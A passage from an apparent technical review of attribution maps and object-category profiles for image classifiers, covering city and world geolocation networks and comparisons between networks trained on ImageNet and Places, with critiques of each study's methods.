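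The object's boundary is also partly a matter of convention. If COCO's annotators had drawn boxes around sink and tap together, the same detector with the same maps would have counted as using less context. Context can also help mark the object's boundary. In a Cityscapes example from Vinogradova and colleagues, the map for "sky" was brightest on a tree. They suggest that the tree may be very informative for finding sky pixels, which is reasonable, since sky has few features of its own and often begins where the branches end.

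The bad cases are usually called "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) says the term refers to the use of unintended cues. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* judges such cues by whether they will still be there when people use the classifier. This is close to reliability on new data, the most common standard in Bell and Wang's review. Such cues can be missing, since boats sometimes sit on trailers, huskies and wolves are often photographed without snow, and copyright signs are not part of horses. By this standard, water is an acceptable cue for boats on a harbour camera but a poor one on a motorway camera.

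Attribution on the object doesn't prove that the classifier uses a good cue either. The Fisher vector classifier had a low ratio for sheep because it used the texture of the wool, which lies inside the box. Bach and colleagues point out that it wasn't using the animal's shape, so it might well respond to a woollen blanket. When a horse fills the picture, a copyright tag can also lie inside the box, and attribution on the tag is then counted as attribution on the horse.

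A common test of attribution methods is whether the brightest pixel of a map lies on the labelled object. For YOLOv3 on COCO, D-RISE maps passed for 97% of detections when the object was marked by a box and 85% when it was marked by an exact mask, compared with 52% and 42% for Grad-CAM. Petsiuk and colleagues object to this test, as Nieradzik and colleagues do, because a network may rely on the background. A correct map for Petsiuk and colleagues' detector with the planted dots should be bright on the dot, and could therefore fail. For the 12% of detections where the D-RISE map passes with a box but fails with a mask, the brightest pixel lies inside the box but off the object. This could mean that the detector uses the background there, or only that D-RISE's random masks were too coarse to follow the outline.

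## Which objects identify a city or a place

Shi and colleagues note that checking whether an explanation map lies on the labelled object doesn't work for places, because a city's name doesn't name any object in the picture. Buildings, sky, road, signs and people may all help to tell one city from another, so a place classifier's profile needs an entry for each.

Intuition is also little help in deciding which objects a network ought to use, because people are bad at the task themselves. On a benchmark of 237 photographs that Theiner and colleagues use, people placed 3.8% within 200 km of the right spot, while the network whose maps the paper analyses placed 51.9%.

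### Tokyo against Pittsburgh

Shi and colleagues trained and tested four networks on about 76,000 photographs of each city, keeping a fifth for testing. VGG11 and ResNet18 are standard designs with 11 and 18 layers. The other two, Simple and Simpler, have only four and three convolutional layers. Test accuracy was 99.98% for VGG11, 99.96% for ResNet18, 99.31% for Simple and 98.18% for Simpler. VGG11 got roughly six of about 30,400 test photographs wrong.

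Accuracy this high calls for caution because a network needs only one reliable difference between the two collections, and that difference could come from the cameras as easily as from the streets. The study also doesn't report whether it kept all photographs of the same spot together in either the training set or the test set. If it didn't, many test photographs overlap with training photographs.

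For each city, the researchers computed R, the fraction of a category's pixels that remains after thresholding. Skyscrapers and ground appeared as distinctive objects only for Pittsburgh, and signboards and fences only for Tokyo. In the master's thesis behind the paper, *Interpretable Deep Visual Place Recognition*, Shi (2018) had already found that buildings and sky were prominent in both cities. In a pilot study by the same group, *Sight-Seeing in the Eyes of Deep Neural Networks* (Khademi, Shi and colleagues, 2018), VGG11 most often highlighted pathways for Pittsburgh and signs with kanji, the Chinese characters in Japanese writing, for Tokyo.

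Signboards are a plausible cue for identifying a city. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) masked the visible text in street photographs from around the world and asked two language models that accept images, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to name the city. Their accuracy fell by 22% to 28%. However, these models are very different from a two-city classifier.

The minimum of 100 pixels per photograph is a reason to be cautious about the word "only" in the result. Signs in the Pittsburgh photographs may have been too small or too rare to reach that minimum, in which case their absence from the profile is not evidence of how the network responds to signs.

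Objects in a shared category can still differ between cities. In Shi's examples, the highlighted buildings in Pittsburgh are tall and mostly steel and glass, while those in Tokyo are low and mostly wood and brick. A network could use these features to tell the cities apart, but both kinds would count as "building".

The two profiles belong to two output classes of the same network. Every network in the study learned from both collections at once, although Shi and colleagues write of objects "learned from" the Pittsburgh or the Tokyo dataset, which could suggest a separate network for each city. Signboards can count as evidence for Tokyo only to the extent that the Pittsburgh photographs lack similar ones. Japanese signs in general would be almost useless to a network that had to tell Tokyo from Osaka. The signboard score therefore reflects a contrast between two sets of photographs, and replacing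 Pittsburgh with another city could change it completely.

R only measures where the attribution lies, and the plotted categories don't include landmarks. The study therefore doesn't show that "urban structures and landmarks drive the model's decisions", although *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models* (Durrieu, Muller and colleagues, 2026) says it does.

#### Checking the masks and grouping the maps

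Shi compared the segmentation network with human labels on 1,000 explanations, half from each city. A person named the one or two main objects among the kept pixels. When all the labels had to match, the network agreed with the person at most about 60% of the time. Some mismatches probably come from wording, since people tend to use broader names than the 150 categories. But agreement was lower for Tokyo than for Pittsburgh, so mask errors may account for part of the difference between the two profiles.

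Shi and colleagues also looked for patterns without using object names. They arranged the VGG11 maps on a plane with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together. Maps from the two cities were mostly in separate areas, and the maps that highlighted walls, sky or buildings formed groups. They take this as a sign that the network had learned meaningful objects.

That conclusion goes too far, because the method compared only the brightness of the map at each position, not what the photograph shows there. Maps that are bright at the top usually highlight sky, and maps bright at the bottom usually highlight road, so these groups would form even if the network recognised neither. The separation of the cities is open to a similar doubt, because the two camera angles in the Pittsburgh collection move objects up or down in the picture and could move the bright areas too.

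### Retrained copies and different architectures

To find out how much the random starting weights affect the maps, Shi and colleagues trained each of their four designs a second time. They rescaled the maps to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the average absolute difference between two networks' maps of the same photograph:

$$AR = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i}\left|A_{1}(i)-A_{2}(i)\right|$$

A₁ and A₂ are the two maps, and H and W are their height and width. A value of 0 means the maps are identical. The table gives the average over all test photographs.

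| Networks compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| ResNet18 and its retrained copy | 0.23 |
| Simple and its retrained copy | 0.24 |
| Simpler and its retrained copy | 0.25 |
| VGG11 and its retrained copy | 0.27 |
| Simple and Simpler | 0.31 |
| ResNet18 and Simple | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 and Simpler | 0.41 |
| VGG11 and Simple | 0.43 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.43 |
| VGG11 and Simpler | 0.45 |

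Any two networks with different architectures differ more than any two retrained copies of the same network. The R values are also similar for retrained copies and dissimilar for different architectures. Shi and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than the random start, and the results clearly support this for these networks.

The size of the differences is harder to interpret. Two maps of random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, would differ by 0.33 on average, and five of the six pairs of designs differ by more than that. Real maps can do so if one highlights a much wider area than the other. For example, if ResNet18's map averages 0.6 and VGG11's averages 0.2, the difference is at least 0.4 even if both peak on the same signboard.

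Even a difference of 0.25 isn't necessarily small for narrow maps. If two maps each have the value 1 on an eighth of the photograph and 0 elsewhere, and the two eighths don't overlap, the maps differ by 0.25 although they share no bright pixels. A baseline would help, such as the average difference between one network's maps of two unrelated photographs.

Some of the width comes from Grad-CAM's grid. According to Shi's thesis, the map has 49 cells for ResNet18, 196 for VGG11, 324 for Simple and 1,764 for Simpler. This could explain much of why ResNet18 seems to use wider regions. It could also contribute to the higher R of the two deep networks in Tokyo, since they have the coarsest grids and wider maps raise R for every category. Reducing all maps to 7 × 7 cells before applying the threshold (0.5 or 0.6 in the thesis) would at least remove the difference in grids.

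Khademi and colleagues say that the shallow network responds more than the deep ones to unwanted bias in the data, such as a clear or cloudy sky. They base this on a visual comparison of maps. Sky is also one of the main objects for VGG11 in the thesis, but a category score for sky wouldn't show whether the weather is the cue.

More recent studies repeat training more often. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) trained ten copies of each architecture to predict how authentic people judge images to be. Grad-CAM maps were highly consistent within an architecture, and LIME maps of the same image correlated at about 0.85. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that maps can change with the random start, but found that correlations based on whole image regions stayed stable for ResNet50 and InceptionV3.

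Category profiles may change less than individual maps when a model is retrained, because attribution can move from one end of a signboard to the other without changing the signboard score. The Tokyo study's results are consistent with this, but it has only one retrained copy per design, which is too few to put an error bar on any category.

### A network for the whole world

A few differences can be enough to tell two cities apart, but Theiner and colleagues studied a network that has to place a photograph anywhere on earth. The network, a ResNet-50, divides the earth's surface into cells and treats each cell as a class. It learned from about 4.7 million Flickr photographs with known coordinates. The researchers computed category scores on up to 25,600 other photographs, using masks from a segmentation network trained on ADE20K.

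They grouped the photographs into bands by the distance between the predicted and true locations, then calculated the median concept influence in each band. A concept influence of 1 is the score expected from a category's area alone.

| Category | Error below 25 km | 25 to 750 km | 750 to 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | 1.51 | 0.73 | 1.58 |
| Sky | 1.29 | 1.38 | 1.15 |
| Building | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
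| Windowpane | 1.04 | 1.74 | 2.13 |
| Person | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Tree | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Grass | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Road | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The second and third tower scores come from the appendix, which uses a lower minimum of ten photographs, so the drop to 0.73 and the return to 1.58 could easily be noise.

Theiner and colleagues find the results plausible because towers, buildings and mountains help identify a place, while grass and roads look similar all over the world. This argument works for bare asphalt, but less well for road markings. Durrieu and colleagues point out that players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where a street photograph was taken, use markings as a cue. Markings cover only a small part of a road, so the road as a whole could have a low score even if a network relied on them. The mean for roads in the first band is 0.30, about four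 times the median, so roads must receive much more attribution in some photographs than in the typical one.

Skyscrapers have a median of only 0.30 in the first band, although they were distinctive for Pittsburgh in the two-city study. The two results use different scores, and the worldwide one rests on few photographs, but both can be true. Many cities, including Tokyo, have skyscrapers, so a skyscraper does little to identify a place among thousands. It can still separate two collections if the photographers in one happened to work near more tall buildings.

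### Why the sky scores so high

The high score for sky surprised Theiner and colleagues, since sky seems even less specific than grass. They suspected that the network uses objects that touch the sky, such as towers and mountain peaks, and that some of the attribution on these objects' outlines falls on the sky side of the border. To test this, they widened the masks by 3 pixels and recomputed the scores. In the first band, the median rose by 0.44 for mountains, 0.34 for towers, 0.17 for buildings and 0.16 for sky. They take the large increases for mountains and towers as confirmation.

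Whether this is right depends on which area the calculation divides by. Suppose a tower covers 50 × 50 pixels, and its score rises from 1.51 to 1.85 when the mask is widened by 3 pixels on each side. If the calculation divides by the area of the widened mask, the added ring must have a score of about 3.2, roughly twice the tower's, which would be good evidence that the outline matters. If it divides by the original area, the ring's score is only 1.3, less than the tower's. The published formula, read literally, uses the widened mask in both the numerator and the denominator, which favours the first reading.

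Even then, the test shows only that attribution is dense near the borders of towers, not that the sky's score comes from there. Shrinking the sky mask by a few pixels would be a more direct test. If the score fell from 1.29 to well below 1, the sky's outline would explain most of the score.

Brightness is another possible explanation, because Integrated Gradients gives more weight to pixels that differ strongly from the baseline. If the baseline is black, a sky pixel of 0.9 gets three times the weight of a road pixel of 0.3, or nine times after squaring the attributions, as this study did. The paper doesn't name its baseline, so this is a guess, but it would also fit the high scores for windowpanes, which are often the brightest part of an indoor photograph. The profile of an untrained network would help to test this, because brightness would raise the sky's score there too.

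The network might also use the area of sky in a photograph. *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (2026) measured the area of text, vehicles, vegetation and sky in photographs from different regions. All four differed between regions, vegetation most strongly and then sky. A large area of sky suggests open country rather than a dense city, so sky could be a real cue even if it looks the same everywhere.

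### What the error bands compare

Scores for people and trees rise from the first band to the third. Theiner and colleagues infer that such categories matter more for rough estimates, when a photograph has few clues to its exact location. But the bands contain different photographs, because the researchers sorted the photographs into bands by how well the network had located them.

The three bands contain about 4,200, 5,600 and 4,700 of the 25,600 photographs, as estimated from the network's accuracy. The published counts suggest that buildings cover at least 5% of the picture in about 44% of photographs in the first band but only 23% in the third. The share for people rises from 29% to 47%. The third band probably contains more portraits and group photographs, where the person is large, sharp and in the middle. A higher score for people there may reflect how the photographer composed the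 picture, even if the network responds to people in the same way everywhere.

An error of 2,000 km is a strange example of a rough estimate, since in much of the world it puts the photograph in the wrong country. The map explains the cell the network chose, so in the third band it shows support for a wrong answer. Objects with high scores there might as easily be misleading as useful. About 43% of the photographs have errors above 2,500 km and are in none of the bands, although they would be the most informative about misleading cues.

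Networks of this type learn coarse, medium and fine divisions of the earth at the same time, with a separate output for each. A cleaner comparison would be to compute explanation maps for the coarse and fine outputs on the same photograph. If people and trees scored higher on the coarse map, differences between photographs couldn't be the reason.

### Eleven countries in Southeast Asia

Syukron, Ekaputra and Widhianingsih (2026) adapted the idea to a newer type of network in *GeoSEAN*. They used CLIP, which had learned from pairs of images and texts, to turn each photograph into a list of numbers. A small classifier then used these numbers to assign each photograph to one of 11 countries, with 85.91% accuracy. To explain the predictions, they combined CLIP's attention weights, which control how much each image patch draws on the others, into one map per photograph. They then computed an area-normalised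 score for each detected object, using the object's box as the mask.

Umbrellas scored 1.02, cars 0.93, and motorcycles and people 0.88 each. Umbrellas were detected 246 times and people 2,298 times. Syukron and colleagues conclude that common objects don't necessarily receive the most attention.

The scores lie much closer together than in the worldwide study, where roads had 0.07 and towers 1.51. This is at least partly because the method uses the whole map instead of the top 2% of pixels, and its boxes include background. Both pull the scores towards 1. The scores have no error bars, so the gap between 0.88 and 1.02 may mean very little.

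A more basic limitation is that the map comes only from CLIP, whose weights stayed fixed, and doesn't depend on the country classifier. Replacing that classifier with an untrained one would leave every score unchanged. Syukron and colleagues acknowledge that the map isn't specific to a country and that the scores measure overlap, which isn't causal evidence. The umbrella score therefore reflects what CLIP emphasises in street scenes, and it can't show that umbrellas help to identify Cambodia or Laos, where most of them appeared.

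The detector also has no categories for shopfronts, lanterns or the density of signs, all of which looked important in the researchers' examples.

### Pieces of objects without names

Durrieu and colleagues avoid a fixed list of categories by leaving the objects unnamed. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100,000 street photographs from France, India and Japan, a third from each. Its accuracy was 88% on the training photographs, 87.42% on the test set and 86.3% on the 600 photographs they used for the explanations, compared with 33% for guessing.

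For each photograph, they computed an attribution map and kept the pixels with the highest values. A segmentation network then cut these areas into pieces that might be a car, part of a wall or a street sign. Each piece received a score from three quantities: the fraction of it that overlaps the kept pixels, its mean attribution, and the attribution at its centre. The score combines them with a geometric mean:

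$$s = (o \cdot m \cdot c)^{1/3}$$

A piece with an overlap o of 0.8, a mean m of 0.6 and a central value c of 0.1 scores 0.36, while the ordinary average would be 0.5. A low value at the centre therefore lowers the score a lot. This penalises shapes such as a fence that turns a corner, because the geometric centre can lie outside the fence.

The researchers discarded pieces with low scores, removed near-duplicates, and put a slightly enlarged rectangle around each remaining piece. They then measured the classifier's accuracy with the rectangles covered (the deletion test) and with everything else covered (the insertion test). For comparison, they repeated both tests ten times per photograph with random rectangles of similar size and coverage.

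Covering the selected rectangles lowered accuracy more than covering random ones, and showing only the selected rectangles preserved more accuracy. This held for every tested combination of four attribution methods (Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, SmoothGrad and Score-CAM) and three segmentation networks. Unlike the two-city and worldwide studies, this one checks whether the highlighted areas affect the answer. Such a test can still miss a cue if another cue can replace it. In an example from *GeoCloak* (2026), a language model identified a photograph's location as Columbus, Ohio, even after the main cue was removed.

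However, the random rectangles are a weak baseline. They often land on plain road or empty sky, whereas a segmentation network tends to pick out complete objects. The selected rectangles might do better because they contain objects, even if the attribution map added nothing. Comparing them with random segments from the same network would test whether the attribution map helps.

The choice of segmentation network changed the results considerably. Durrieu and colleagues compared three versions of the Segment Anything Model (MobileSAM, SAM2 and SAM3) with the same classifier. SAM2 did poorly in the deletion test, probably because it found few pieces and the rectangles covered little of the photograph. SAM3 found many more pieces and did better in both tests. A comparison of two classifiers would therefore need the same segmentation network and the same coverage for both.

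The procedure also depended on named concepts again, because the researchers prompted SAM3 with about 200 concepts that a language model had extracted from a GeoGuessr guidebook. Human players look for these things, so a cue that no player has noticed could again be missing from the list.

The researchers saw vehicles, walls, street signs and road markings among the selected pieces. They didn't add up the attribution for each kind of object, so the results don't show whether signs matter more for Japan than for France. That comparison would require grouping similar pieces and naming the groups, which would give a category profile for each country from the same classifier.

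## Comparing networks trained on different datasets

The Tokyo and Pittsburgh profiles came from one network trained on photographs from both cities. To see how a dataset affects the explanations, researchers need to compare separate networks, each trained on a different dataset. Suppose cars get 36% of the attribution from a network trained to classify objects on ImageNet and 14% from one trained to classify scenes on Places. The training data could explain the gap, but so could a different architecture, test photographs that suit one network better, or random variation during training.

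### What has to stay the same

The two networks need the same architecture and training settings. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, trained several versions of AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, on the same scene photographs. They checked which filters responded to something nameable, such as a texture or an object. Without dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, more filters responded to textures and fewer to objects. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer, sharply reduced the number of nameable filters. These changes did not show up in accuracy, which was 49.2% without dropout, 50.5% with batch normalisation and about 50% for the standard version.

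Starting weights also affect the comparison. When Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on Places, 139 of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer still responded to the same concept. A network trained this way retains some of what it learned from ImageNet, so a clean comparison trains both networks from random weights.

The test photographs, masks, attribution method and coverage should also be the same for both networks. Each category then has the same area in both cases, so correcting for size matters less than it does when ranking categories. The photographs should not come from either training set, and should preferably be a mix of object and scene pictures.

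Choosing which output score to explain is harder, because ImageNet has no label "bedroom" and Places has no label "tench". One option is to explain each network's top answer, but for the same street image, one map might then explain "cab" and the other "crosswalk", so the profiles would differ partly because the maps explain different labels. Another option is to freeze both networks and train only a new final layer on a common set of labels. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) describes this step for bird classifiers trained on different versions of a dataset. However, the new layer is trained to use features that help with the common task, which may hide some of the difference between the networks. It seems best to report results from both methods.

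### A distance between two profiles

Two lists of 150 category scores are hard to compare by eye. If the scores are shares of attribution that add up to 1, a simple summary is the total variation distance:

$$TV(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - q_c|$$

Here p_c and q_c are the shares of attribution that fall on category c in the two networks. The distance is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no category in common. It equals the fraction of attribution that would have to move between categories to turn one profile into the other. Pixels without a category need their own entry, or the shares won't add up to 1.

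The following numbers are invented.

| Category | ImageNet, run 1 | ImageNet, run 2 | Places, run 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Building | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Person | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Sky | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Road | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The differences between the first ImageNet run and the Places run are 0.22, 0.16, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.02. They add up to 0.52, and the distance is half that, 0.26. The distance between the two ImageNet runs is 0.04.

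Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the categories:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_c d_c^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In this formula, d_c is the difference between the two ranks of category c, and n is the number of categories. Cars rank first in the ImageNet network and third in the Places network, so their difference is 2. The differences for building, person, sky and road are 1, 1, 2 and 0. The squares of all five differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. The two ImageNet runs have the same category order, so their ρ is 1.

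Total variation changes little when a small category grows by a large factor. If the share of signboards triples from 1% to 3%, this adds only about 0.02 to the total variation. Rank correlation gives small categories as much weight as large ones, so in a list of 150 it can drop merely because dozens of tiny shares have swapped places. It also works for area-normalised scores, which don't add up to 1. Whichever measure researchers choose, they should also report the individual differences, because a distance of 0.26 doesn't show that cars account for most of it.

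### How many training runs

Total variation can't be negative, so noise always pushes it up, and even two networks trained on the same data will have a distance above zero. The distance between networks trained on different datasets is evidence that the datasets matter only if it is clearly larger than the distance between networks trained on the same dataset.

With five runs per dataset, a permutation test can compare two datasets. It starts with the average distance between networks from different datasets minus the average distance between networks from the same dataset. The test recomputes this difference for each of the 126 ways to divide the ten networks into two groups of five. If the true division gives the largest value, the probability of this happening by chance is 1/126, or about 0.008. With three runs per dataset there are only ten divisions, so the probability can't fall below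 0.1 however large the difference is. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least four runs per dataset, which give 35 divisions.

Published evidence suggests that networks differ less between training runs than between datasets, just as they differed less between runs than between architectures in the Tokyo study. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet three times from new random weights and found similar numbers of nameable filters each time. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, two bird classifiers with different random starts were highly similar, while a classifier pre-trained on ImageNet had many concepts unlike those of a network trained only on birds. Neither comparison used category scores, so each is at best a reason to expect the profiles to behave the same way.

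### Object frequency and the training task

A difference that survives this test can still have two causes. One is how often each object appears in the training photographs. A network trained on almost no photographs of dogs has had no chance to learn a filter for them. The other is the training task, which determines whether an object is useful to detect. Nearly every indoor photograph in Places contains a wall, but detecting a wall does little to distinguish a bedroom from an office, while detecting a bed helps a lot.

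ImageNet and Places differ in both their labels and how often each object appears, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. Training networks on the same photographs with different labels can isolate the effect of the labels. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) trains networks from random weights on ImageNet photographs, some with the original 1,000 categories and others with a much smaller set. Every object is equally common for all of these networks, so if someone computed their category profiles, any differences would have to come from the labels or from chance. To measure the effect of frequency, one could keep the labels and remove, say, half of the photographs that contain a car.

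### Object detectors in ImageNet and Places networks

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known comparison of the two datasets. It compares two AlexNet networks trained from scratch, one on 1.3 million pictures from ImageNet and the other on 2.4 million pictures of 205 types of scene from Places.

They first ran about 200,000 pictures, roughly half showing objects and half scenes, through both networks and looked at the 100 that activated each layer most. In an early layer, ImageNet pictures made up 55 of the 100 for the ImageNet network and 47 for the Places network. In the last layer before the output, they made up 78 and 24. The effect of the training data appears mainly in the later layers. The distance between two Grad-CAM profiles therefore probably depends on the layer, and an early layer would make the networks look more alike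 than they are.

To find out what the filters detect, the researchers showed online workers the 60 image regions that activated each filter most strongly. The workers named the common theme, marked the regions that didn't fit, and sorted the theme into one of six types, from simple colours to whole scenes. About 60% of the filters in each layer had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their regions. Among these, the Places network had more filters for whole objects and scenes, and the ImageNet network had more for colours, simple shapes and parts of objects.

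The ImageNet network, trained to name objects, had fewer filters for whole objects than the Places network, trained to name scenes. In both networks, the filters in the later layers seem to detect the components of whatever the label names, which are parts for an object and objects for a scene. The ImageNet network had 15 filters for dogs and several more for dogs' legs and bodies. The Places network had 15 for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps, each tuned to a different kind of lamp.

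Zhou and colleagues then asked whether frequency or usefulness explains which objects get filters. They used 8,220 fully labelled photographs from the SUN database, covering the same 205 scene categories as the Places network's training data. The number of filters for an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appears and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it is the most informative object. Taken separately, frequency therefore accounts for about 29% of the variation in the number of filters, and usefulness for about 71%.

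This favours the task over frequency, but the two overlap because an object that never appears can't be informative. The result also rests on a single network, and the counts come from SUN because nobody had labelled the objects in the training photographs. Of the 256 filters, 115 didn't detect objects, and the researchers say they can't rule out other representations, such as textures, alongside the objects.

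The difference between the datasets also appears in architectures other than AlexNet. In the paper on the Places database, Zhou and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of three architectures, each trained once on Places and once on ImageNet. The Places activations were ahead by 12 to 14 percentage points on the SUN397 scene benchmark, while the ImageNet activations were ahead by 22 to 36 points on the Caltech256 object benchmark. Because all three architectures show the same pattern, it is unlikely to be due to chance in a single training run.

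#### Detector counts are not category scores

The 2017 study used object masks instead of workers. It marked the places where a filter's activity was in its top 0.5%, then divided the area these places shared with a mask by the area that either one covered. A filter with a value above 0.04 counted as a detector. By this measure, networks trained on Places had detectors for more concepts than those trained on ImageNet.

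The count may somewhat underrate networks trained on ImageNet. If the list of masks has only "dog", fifteen filters that respond to different breeds count as one concept. Many of the masks also come from ADE20K, which consists mostly of scenes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a filter for anything missing from the list scores poorly.

A more serious problem with drawing conclusions about category profiles from detector counts is that two networks can have very different counts and identical profiles. In an experiment in the same paper, the researchers mixed the outputs of the 256 filters with a random rotation, which loses no information, and the number of different detectors fell by 80%. Yet the layers above can undo the rotation exactly, in which case the network gives the same output for every picture. Integrated Gradients depends only on how the output changes with the picture, so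 its maps would stay the same too. The counts are evidence about what a network represents, but they are not enough to show that its answers rely on it.

### Which objects a scene network needs

In the 2014 study, Zhou and colleagues reduced photographs to the least that the Places network still recognised. They started with a correctly recognised SUN photograph and removed one labelled object at a time, always the one whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene. They stopped when the network got the scene wrong. The table gives the percentage of reduced photographs that still contained a given object.

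| Scene | Objects that survived |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Art gallery | painting 81%, picture 58% |
| Amusement park | carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
| Bookstore | bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |

The bedroom row fits the idea that an object's usefulness to the network matters more than its frequency. Walls are at least as common as beds in bedroom photographs and often take up more of the picture, but the network could usually recognize a bedroom without them.

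Comparing the percentages of different objects is riskier, because the paper doesn't specify whether they were calculated over all photographs or only those that originally contained the object. If only two thirds of the amusement park photographs had a roller coaster, a figure of 50% for all photographs would mean that the roller coaster remained in three quarters of those that had one. Like grid saliency, the procedure can also miss redundant cues, so a low percentage may understate how well the network can use an object.

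The researchers didn't do the same for the ImageNet network, which has no scene labels to preserve. They could use the same procedure on it if it had a new final layer for scenes. Until someone does this, the 87% for beds applies only to one scene network and can't show that training on Places made beds more important.

### Object size

Differences in object size can look like differences in preference. In *Scene recognition with CNNs*, Herranz, Jiang and Li (2018) measured the labelled objects in ImageNet and SUN. An ImageNet image usually contains one object that fills much of the frame, while a SUN image contains many small ones.

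Herranz and colleagues cut out objects from the 75 most frequent categories in SUN, scaled them to between 10% and 100% of the frame, and trained linear classifiers on the activations of an ImageNet network and a Places network. Without any background, both networks did best when the object nearly filled the frame, and at that size the ImageNet network was slightly ahead. This is surprising because the Places network was trained on objects much more similar to those in SUN, whereas ImageNet contains many dogs and cats. Herranz and colleagues suggest that training on objects of a similar size to the test objects may matter more than training on the same kinds of objects.

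With the background left in, the networks did about equally well on large objects, but the Places network did much better on small ones. Smaller objects leave more of the scene visible, and the Places network has probably learned which objects go with which surroundings.

The same reversal appeared in scene recognition. The researchers enlarged each photograph to various sizes and ran the networks on 227 × 227 pixel patches. The Places network was best when one patch covered the whole scene. The ImageNet network was better once the photograph was more than about 643 pixels wide, at which point a patch covered roughly a third of its width and often held a single object.

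Category scores can depend on how large objects appear in an image. An ImageNet network might give signboards little attribution in a wide street view only because they are too small there, and much more if the same street were shown at twice the size. A reader who saw only the first result would wrongly conclude that the dataset had taught the network to disregard signboards. Computing the profiles at several magnifications, or separately for small and large objects, would reveal this mistake.

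### The colour of object and background

One would expect a scene network to use more of the background than an object network. Photographs make this hard to test, because objects and backgrounds change together. Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, got around the problem by rendering pictures from 3D models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds. They could then vary the model and one colour independently and measure how much of the variation inside the network each accounted for:

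$$R_k = \frac{\mathrm{var}(F_k)}{\mathrm{var}(F)}$$

F is the list of activations in a layer. F_k is its average for each setting of factor k, taken over all settings of the other factors. If k is background colour, for example, F_k contains the average activations over all chairs on red, over all chairs on blue, and so on. R_k is the variance of these averages divided by the total variance. In this example, a high R_k means the layer's activations change a lot with the background colour, whichever chair is shown.

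The table gives the results for the last layer before the output. Two experiments used rendered pictures, one varying the object's colour and the other the background's. A third experiment used a plain square on a plain background and varied both colours together.

| Pictures | What varied in colour | Places network | ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered objects | Object | 34.9% | 24.0% |
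| Rendered objects | Background | 35.1% | 14.4% |
| Plain square | Square | 13.4% | 19.2% |
| Plain square | Background | 51.1% | 39.9% |

When the pictures show objects, background colour accounts for more than twice as much variation in the Places network as in the ImageNet network. Both networks have the AlexNet design, so the architecture can't explain this gap. The object's colour matters more than the background's in the ImageNet network and about as much in the Places network. The gap in background colour is smaller in an earlier layer (24.3% against 17.3%), which agrees with the finding that the networks differ more in their later layers. Aubry and Russell suggest that colour indicates the type of scene better than the type of object.

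These results support the expectation, but only for colour. A network could respond strongly to a green background and still be unable to tell a lawn from a billiard table. The measurements are also of activations rather than output scores, and some changes in activations may not affect the output. A higher outside-inside relevance ratio for Places networks on the same photographs would be more direct evidence.

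### Cars, façades and skylines

Arandjelović, Gronat and colleagues (2015) come closest to comparing category profiles for city photographs, with a set of maps in *NetVLAD*. They trained a network to recognise the exact place in a photograph by finding the most similar picture in a database with known positions. They compared it with two networks that had not been trained for this task, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places. To make each map, they moved a grey square of 100 × 100 pixels across the photograph and recorded how much the network's internal description of the photograph changed at each position.

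The ImageNet network responded strongly to cars, which are among its labels, and to round shapes, which the researchers connect with the 12 kinds of ball in ImageNet. The network trained on exact places responded to façades and skylines but hardly to cars and people. The Places network responded only weakly to everything, perhaps because a façade with one part covered is still a façade.

This evidence is qualitative. It consists of example photographs that the researchers chose, and nobody added up the response for each object category or retrained the networks to see whether the maps would change. The photographs aren't neutral test images, because the place-recognition network was trained on other parts of the same Pittsburgh collection. That network also started from pre-trained weights. Street photographs with object masks would be enough to turn the maps into profiles. However, shares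 of attribution always add up to 1, so the profiles would hide the weak response of the Places network unless the total response were also reported.

The same paper has a good example of how the task can change how useful an object is without changing how often it appears. In one experiment, the network learned from pictures of each place taken on the same occasion. The same parked cars appear in all the pictures of a place, and Arandjelović and colleagues say the network learned to use the cars to recognise it. When the training pictures came from different years, the cars had changed and only the buildings remained. On test photographs, the best match was within 25 metres of the right spot 38.7% of the time after the first kind of training and 68.5% after the second. Streets have about as many cars in both cases, but a car helps to match two pictures only in the first. The explanation is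 convincing, though the paper reports no measurement of how much the first network relied on cars.

### Comparisons of newer networks

Most of the evidence so far comes from AlexNet, a 2012 design, but more recent studies compare newer networks by the concepts inside them. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) labels what individual neurons respond to and groups the labels into categories such as colours, textures, objects, and places and buildings. It covers three vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. One was trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, one is CLIP, and one (DINOv2) was trained on 142 million unlabelled pictures. These networks differ in both training data and training task, so either could explain a difference between them.

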